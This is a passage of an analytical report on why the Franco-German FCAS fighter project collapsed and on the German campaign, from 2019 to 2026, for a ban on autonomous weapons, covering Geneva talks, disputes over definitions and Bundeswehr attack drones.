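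Archambault's explanation seems better, at least for how the dispute could last so long. Dassault may well have been a difficult partner, but ministers had to decide what the aircraft was for, and they had not done so eight years after the project began. By comparison, the French company Safran and the German company MTU made progress on the engine through a joint venture, with Safran taking the rear part and MTU the front, until the dispute over the jet held them up too.

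### Whether cost mattered

None of these explanations includes the total cost as a reason for the break. Rinke reported that Merz questioned whether Germany still needed a crewed fighter of this kind, but Merz's stated objections were about what the jet had to do. A reader of Pletsch's study might well ask the same question, but there is no sign that Merz took it from the study.

When money came up in the quarrel, the question was mainly who would receive it. In a confidential paper that leaked in November 2025, the German aerospace association BDLI complained that German taxes would pay for concentrating the industry in France. Trappier claimed that Dassault could build a cheaper and better aircraft if it had clear control.

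The larger German defence budget may have made the break easier. In February 2026 BDLI's head, Marie-Christine von Hahn, and IG Metall's deputy leader, Jürgen Kerner, wrote that a well-funded federal budget allowed Germany to start its own programme and look for partners later. Wagner takes this to mean that a German jet, once far too expensive, is now affordable. If Wagner is right, FCAS became easier to abandon because politicians worried less about cost, which is nearly the opposite of what Greenpeace wanted.

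Wagner's article is also the best evidence against crediting the study with the approaching failure of FCAS. He had every reason to point to an IMI colleague's success, and he quotes Pletsch's figures at length. But he attributes the failure to the dispute over technology and work shares, and explicitly rules out ethical concerns and strict export rules as the cause.

The study was useful to campaigners. After it appeared, the German alliance "Stop FCAS!" began a new campaign aimed at members of the Bundestag, who still had to vote on further billions in funding. The budget committee had to approve the second phase, in which the companies would have built flying test aircraft, before it could begin. The programme never reached that phase, so the vote that the study could most plausibly have influenced apparently never took place.

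### What is left of FCAS

The combat cloud is the part most likely to survive. A German official quoted in Shephard Media's *FCAS future fighter jet collapse* said it would continue as a "European system of systems". Rinke's European source expected the remaining parts to keep the name FCAS, largely so that Macron would not have to declare the whole project over.

Archambault is sceptical because the engine, the sensors and the network all have to fit a particular aircraft, and contracts for several of them had expired or were about to. Sprenger (2026) reported in June, in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*, that the existing contracts would end in 2026 and that companies wanted the government to keep paying for work on a new fighter. So the German government may save some of the work, but probably as part of a new programme with new aims.

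Within days of FCAS collapsing, Airbus and seven other companies announced "Team Gen 6", a German industry alliance to build a new fighter, according to Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*. Defence minister Boris Pistorius has since ruled out a purely German jet because he thinks the country's industry could not build one alone.

Linnemann (2026) reported in November, in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*, that Pistorius wants to choose a direction by the end of March 2027. Germany could join GCAP, the fighter programme of Britain, Italy and Japan, or start another European project with Spain and perhaps Saab. Italy reportedly wanted to admit Germany only as an observer, with no part in designing the aircraft. The Italian government denied this and described observer status as a first step towards full membership.

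The end of the joint jet therefore does not mean that Germany saves its share of Pletsch's €1.1 trillion to €2 trillion. It will still have to develop or buy another fighter and maintain it for decades, and Chatham House expects France and Germany to lose much of the saving from cooperation if they build separate aircraft. The choice of replacement also affects what Germany spends in the meantime. GCAP's partners plan to have their jet in service in 2035, while a new German-Swedish jet would not be ready until the early 2040s and would leave the air force relying on its existing fighters for longer.

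## The German campaign against autonomous weapons

In March 2019, several years before he estimated the cost of FCAS, Pletsch criticised it and a planned Franco-German tank because both were to include highly autonomous components and tests with drone swarms were already under way. His criticism appeared in a DFG-VK press release, *Killer Roboter stoppen!* (2019), which also announced that the organisation had joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and that Pletsch represented it there.

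### What the coalition wants and who belongs to it

The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, wants new international law to secure "meaningful human control" over the use of force. It has more than 250 member organisations and academic partners in over 70 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *member organisations*. The coalition had about a hundred when DFG-VK joined.

*Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), a technology assessment for the Bundestag by Reinhard Grünwald and Christoph Kehl, lists three conditions for meaningful human control. The people planning an attack must know enough about its aim, context and effects; a person must start it by a deliberate act; and those responsible must be answerable for the consequences. Some experts expected FCAS pilots to have three to five seconds to judge a target, which would make the first condition hard to meet.

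In 2019 the campaign's German spokesperson was Thomas Küchenmeister of Facing Finance, a Berlin association. The association still runs the campaign's German website, which it lists as one of its own in the Lobbyregister's *Facing Finance e.V* (2026). Twelve signatories backed the campaign's demand in an open letter that Facing Finance (2019) sent to foreign minister Heiko Maas on 10 March. They included Human Rights Watch, Greenpeace, Oxfam, the church charities Brot für die Welt and Misereor, the German section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, and DFG-VK. The letter asked Germany to support a binding ban in Geneva and to adopt a national moratorium until a treaty existed.

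Most of these groups are not pacifist, and nobody has to be a pacifist to want such a ban. Even the Federation of German Industries (BDI), whose members include the arms company Rheinmetall, called for one. But a manufacturer can easily support a ban that it does not expect to affect its products. Two months after the BDI's call, Rheinmetall's chief executive told shareholders that the company made no autonomous or even semi-autonomous systems.

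### The Berlin meeting of March 2019

The campaign held its global meeting in Berlin because it thought Germany might take the lead. The 2013 coalition agreement had committed the government to working for a ban on fully automated weapons, and the 2018 agreement did the same for autonomous weapons. In September 2018 Maas asked the UN General Assembly to support a German initiative for a ban "before it is too late". In Geneva, however, German diplomats were working with France on a non-binding political declaration.

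Activists from 35 countries attended the meeting, according to DW's *Resistance to killer robots growing* (2019). On 21 March they put a life-sized robot in front of the Brandenburg Gate, and about 200 people attended a public event that evening. Nearly 100 campaigners then spent two days in workshops on topics such as finding allies in parliament and working with technology companies. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2020) lists Pletsch as DFG-VK's only participant and says that DFG-VK joined after the meeting. DFG-VK had announced its membership two days before the meeting, so the formalities may have taken a little longer.

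The campaigners could cite an Ipsos survey published that January, in which 72% of German respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 14% supported them. Opposition was much less common in the Bundeswehr's 2013 survey, though that survey was about armed drones.

The German government said it favoured a ban in principle but had chosen the weaker declaration as a tactic to keep talking to countries such as the United States. Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines, replied that anyone waiting for American support would wait forever. Pletsch said in the DFG-VK release that "the first step threatens to be the last".

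Williams has been right so far, since the United States still opposes binding rules. But a German demand for a ban would not have produced one in Geneva either, because decisions there require consensus. The better argument for the demand was that it might have encouraged other European governments to do the same.

### The motions in the Bundestag

The Greens and the Left, then both in opposition, tried to use parliament to commit the government to a ban. One motion, which the Bundestag published, contrasted the two coalition agreements with the Franco-German declaration and called for an explicit ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The other parliamentary groups voted down both parties' motions, according to netzpolitik.org's *Killer Roboter stoppen!*. Those groups included the Social Democrats, who had themselves promised a ban. The vote is weak evidence of what individual members thought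 of a ban, because German governing parties routinely reject opposition motions.

Three proposals failed, apparently in 2020, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. The two parties wanted Germany to agree a treaty with whichever states were willing, outside the UN weapons convention if necessary. According to the blog, the treaty would have changed very little at first, because the other willing states neither intended to build autonomous weapons nor were able to. Germany would have been an exception because it had a large arms industry and plans for highly autonomous aircraft.

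### Pletsch at the Geneva talks

Pletsch attended the Geneva talks in August 2019, the first time DFG-VK had been there. His account, which Informationsstelle Militarisierung (2019) published that October, begins with the history of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States adopted the convention in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or cannot be aimed at soldiers alone. They add a protocol for each kind of weapon, and some campaigners regard the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers as a model because it banned a weapon early. But many states found the CCW's rules on landmines too weak, and its members never agreed on cluster munitions. Smaller groups of governments then negotiated separate treaties on both. Pletsch concluded that the CCW can serve as an "incubator", where states learn about a weapon and find partners for a ban elsewhere.

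In August, Pletsch mostly saw delegates argue over words and punctuation. Russia had insisted on only seven days of formal talks that year. The American delegation got explicit references to human control removed from the report by threatening to reject it, and the Russian delegation said that autonomy was not a central feature of autonomous weapons. Germany argued for keeping a passage about the technology's benefits, which Pletsch found overly optimistic. Afterwards the German foreign office's disarmament commissioner welcomed a "strong" result and looked forward to a "normative framework", a phrase that Pletsch thought could mean everything or nothing.

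Pletsch thought that either the government wanted a ban and had to accept that the CCW would not produce one, or it was not serious and liked having a forum where it could talk without acting. ECFR's *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »* offers a less cynical explanation. Germany wanted a common position with France, which did not support a full ban, and may have worried about limiting its options while it was still writing a national AI strategy. This seems more likely than pure pretence, though it had much the same effect in Geneva.

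### The German definition

In his Geneva article, Pletsch explains in more detail the objection to the German definition that he repeated in the 2020 talk. He says the definition separates automated weapons, which are acceptable, from autonomous ones, which are not. To count as autonomous, a system has to assess a changing situation and respond without relying on a list of preset targets. It must then reason and choose the best way to reach its goal. The definition also mentions the ability to learn and "self-awareness".

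A ban using this definition would presumably miss even weapons that already attack by themselves. The Israeli Harpy attacks radars by itself, but it would probably count as automated because its makers programmed it to look for them. Pletsch added that the definition would conveniently exempt the next European fighter and tank as well. It also made it easy to give an official assurance. In a 2019 interview, the German brigadier general Gerald Funke said that the Bundeswehr had no autonomous weapons and planned none, and in the same answer described autonomous systems as not yet existing.

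"Self-awareness" may be less absurd than it sounds. Pletsch noted that it can be translated into German as either self-perception or self-consciousness, and an engineer might only mean that a machine monitors its own position and condition, as many drones do. But the requirement to act without preset targets would still exclude most of these drones, so Pletsch's objection does not depend on the most absurd reading of the word.

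Other definitions give very different answers to whether autonomous weapons already exist. SWP's *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study from the think tank where Dahlmann worked, defines them much as the Red Cross does, and weapons that fit this definition were already in use. Grünwald and Kehl count a weapon as autonomous only if it can act purposefully in a complex environment without any human control, and they concluded in 2020 that no such weapon existed. They also observed that governments tend to choose definitions that suit their interests.

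Germany's wording has since moved towards human control. By about 2020, Germany was arguing that states could regulate these weapons without first agreeing on every part of a definition. In a working paper for the CCW, Germany (2024) refers to "autonomous functions in weapons systems", a broader category than machines that reason and learn. According to Çetin and Menninger, Germany made human control a key requirement in its May 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general. It also supported a two-tier approach, in which states would ban weapons that cannot operate under human control and within the law, and regulate the rest.

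They also list Germany among the countries that support a legally binding instrument. This is a real change from the 2019 declaration and roughly what the campaign had asked for. But in a parliamentary question that the Bundestag (2024) published in April, members still accused the government of introducing restrictive wording and definitions of little practical use.

### The 2024 policy paper

Çetin, writing for DFG-VK, and Jennifer Menninger, for the Women's International League, argue that Germany's guidelines for a feminist foreign policy oblige it to lead the effort against autonomous weapons. In the guidelines, published in March 2023, the foreign office promised stronger humanitarian arms control, AI free of discrimination, and a role for civil society. Çetin and Menninger criticize Germany's submission to the UN for not even mentioning the guidelines.

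Çetin and Menninger's feminist argument is mainly about who would suffer from mistakes. Researchers have found that AI systems make different errors depending on skin type and gender. A weapon developed in Europe or North America and used elsewhere might therefore pick the wrong person because of their skin colour or features, or mistake a disabled person's behaviour for a threat. Better data would help, but Çetin and Menninger do not think it would be enough, because a machine does not understand the social setting in which people act.

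They also repeat a thought experiment from Ray Acheson of the Women's International League, in which someone programs autonomous weapons to commit sexual violence and the machines obey because they have no empathy or doubts. This argument is weaker than the one from bias, which rests on failures that engineers can measure today. Whoever gave such an order would already be committing a crime, and the scenario is remote from any weapon in the paper.

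Çetin and Menninger make ten demands of the German government. The most far-reaching is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the Red Cross also wants. They call for a national directive with legal and ethical standards, a regular exchange with civil society, and help for poorer countries that cannot afford to follow the talks. They also want Germany to propose a UN resolution aimed at a binding treaty. The other demands concern research, public dialogue, programmes for young people, and the place of autonomous weapons in Germany's policy on women, peace and security and in meetings on feminist foreign policy.

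The demand for a UN resolution could matter most, because the General Assembly decides by vote and no single country can block it. In December 2023, 152 countries, including Germany, voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, with four against and eleven abstaining. In it, the Assembly only asked the secretary-general to collect opinions, so the resolution was much easier to support than a treaty would be. Çetin and Menninger nevertheless count 125 countries in favour of binding rules and ten openly against.

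Holding a government to its own guidelines is a sensible way to lobby it, but this only works while the guidelines are in force. Sweden, the first country to announce a feminist foreign policy, had already abandoned that policy.

### The case for autonomous weapons

According to Grünwald and Kehl, autonomous weapons have a military advantage because they need no radio link and do not have to wait for a person to decide. The war in Ukraine has made operating without a radio link especially valuable. Çetin and Menninger themselves describe the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone that can find and attack targets where communications are blocked. A country that gave up such drones could be at a serious disadvantage against an enemy that kept them.

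The campaign only partly answers this. The signatories of the 2019 letter warned that autonomous weapons would make it easier to start wars, speed up the fighting and increase the risk of escalation. These are good reasons for all countries to accept limits together, but less convincing ones for Germany to stop alone, as the letter's proposed moratorium would have required.

Supporters also expect fewer civilian deaths, because machines could be more precise and would not kill out of anger or revenge. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who helped found the campaign, replies that machines cannot reliably tell fighters from civilians, and points to facial recognition systems that have mistaken innocent people for criminals. Better software could weaken that objection. A harder problem, described in the letter, is that the law requires an attacker to weigh the expected military advantage against the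 likely harm to civilians, and no sensor can measure either.

Pletsch asks whether reducing a person to data points that lead to their death is compatible with human dignity. This question would remain even if an autonomous weapon never made a mistake. However, landmines and artillery shells also kill without considering the victim as a person, so people who accept those weapons may not be persuaded.

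Other governments say that existing law is sufficient. In 2019 the CCW states confirmed in a set of guiding principles that it applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible. But existing law does not settle the question the campaign cares about most, because governments disagree on how much control it requires before an attack. The United States rejects "meaningful human control" and prefers "appropriate levels of human judgement", partly because it thinks less human involvement can sometimes make a weapon faster and more precise.

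### The talks and Germany's attack drones in 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding agreement by 2026. Before the CCW conference that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, but not Germany, proposed starting negotiations. The conference ended on 21 November with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States, and Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", while UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement".

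The outcome fits Pletsch's 2019 article, whose subtitle already blamed a blockade by the United States and Russia. He wanted Germany to leave the Geneva talks behind and negotiate a treaty with willing partners. Germany has preferred to wait for its allies. According to SWP (2022), the government wanted agreement with the United States, France and the Netherlands first and was watching the war in Ukraine. Two years later, Germany still called the CCW's expert group the key forum.

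The debate over definitions has practical consequences because the Bundeswehr is acquiring one-way attack drones. The German models include the HX-2, from the Munich company Helsing, and the Virtus, from the start-up Stark. When Helsing presented the HX-2 in December 2024, it said that the drone could search for and attack targets without a continuous data connection, and that a human operator would stay "in or on the loop" for critical decisions. The distinction matters because an operator "on" the loop can only veto the drone's decisions, and cannot do even that if jamming cuts the connection.

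Under the Red Cross definition, the HX-2 and the Virtus would therefore be autonomous weapons if an operator let them choose and attack a target by themselves, but not if the operator had picked the target first. Under the definition that Pletsch criticised, both drones would probably count as automated however the Bundeswehr used them, as long as they searched for preprogrammed types of target.
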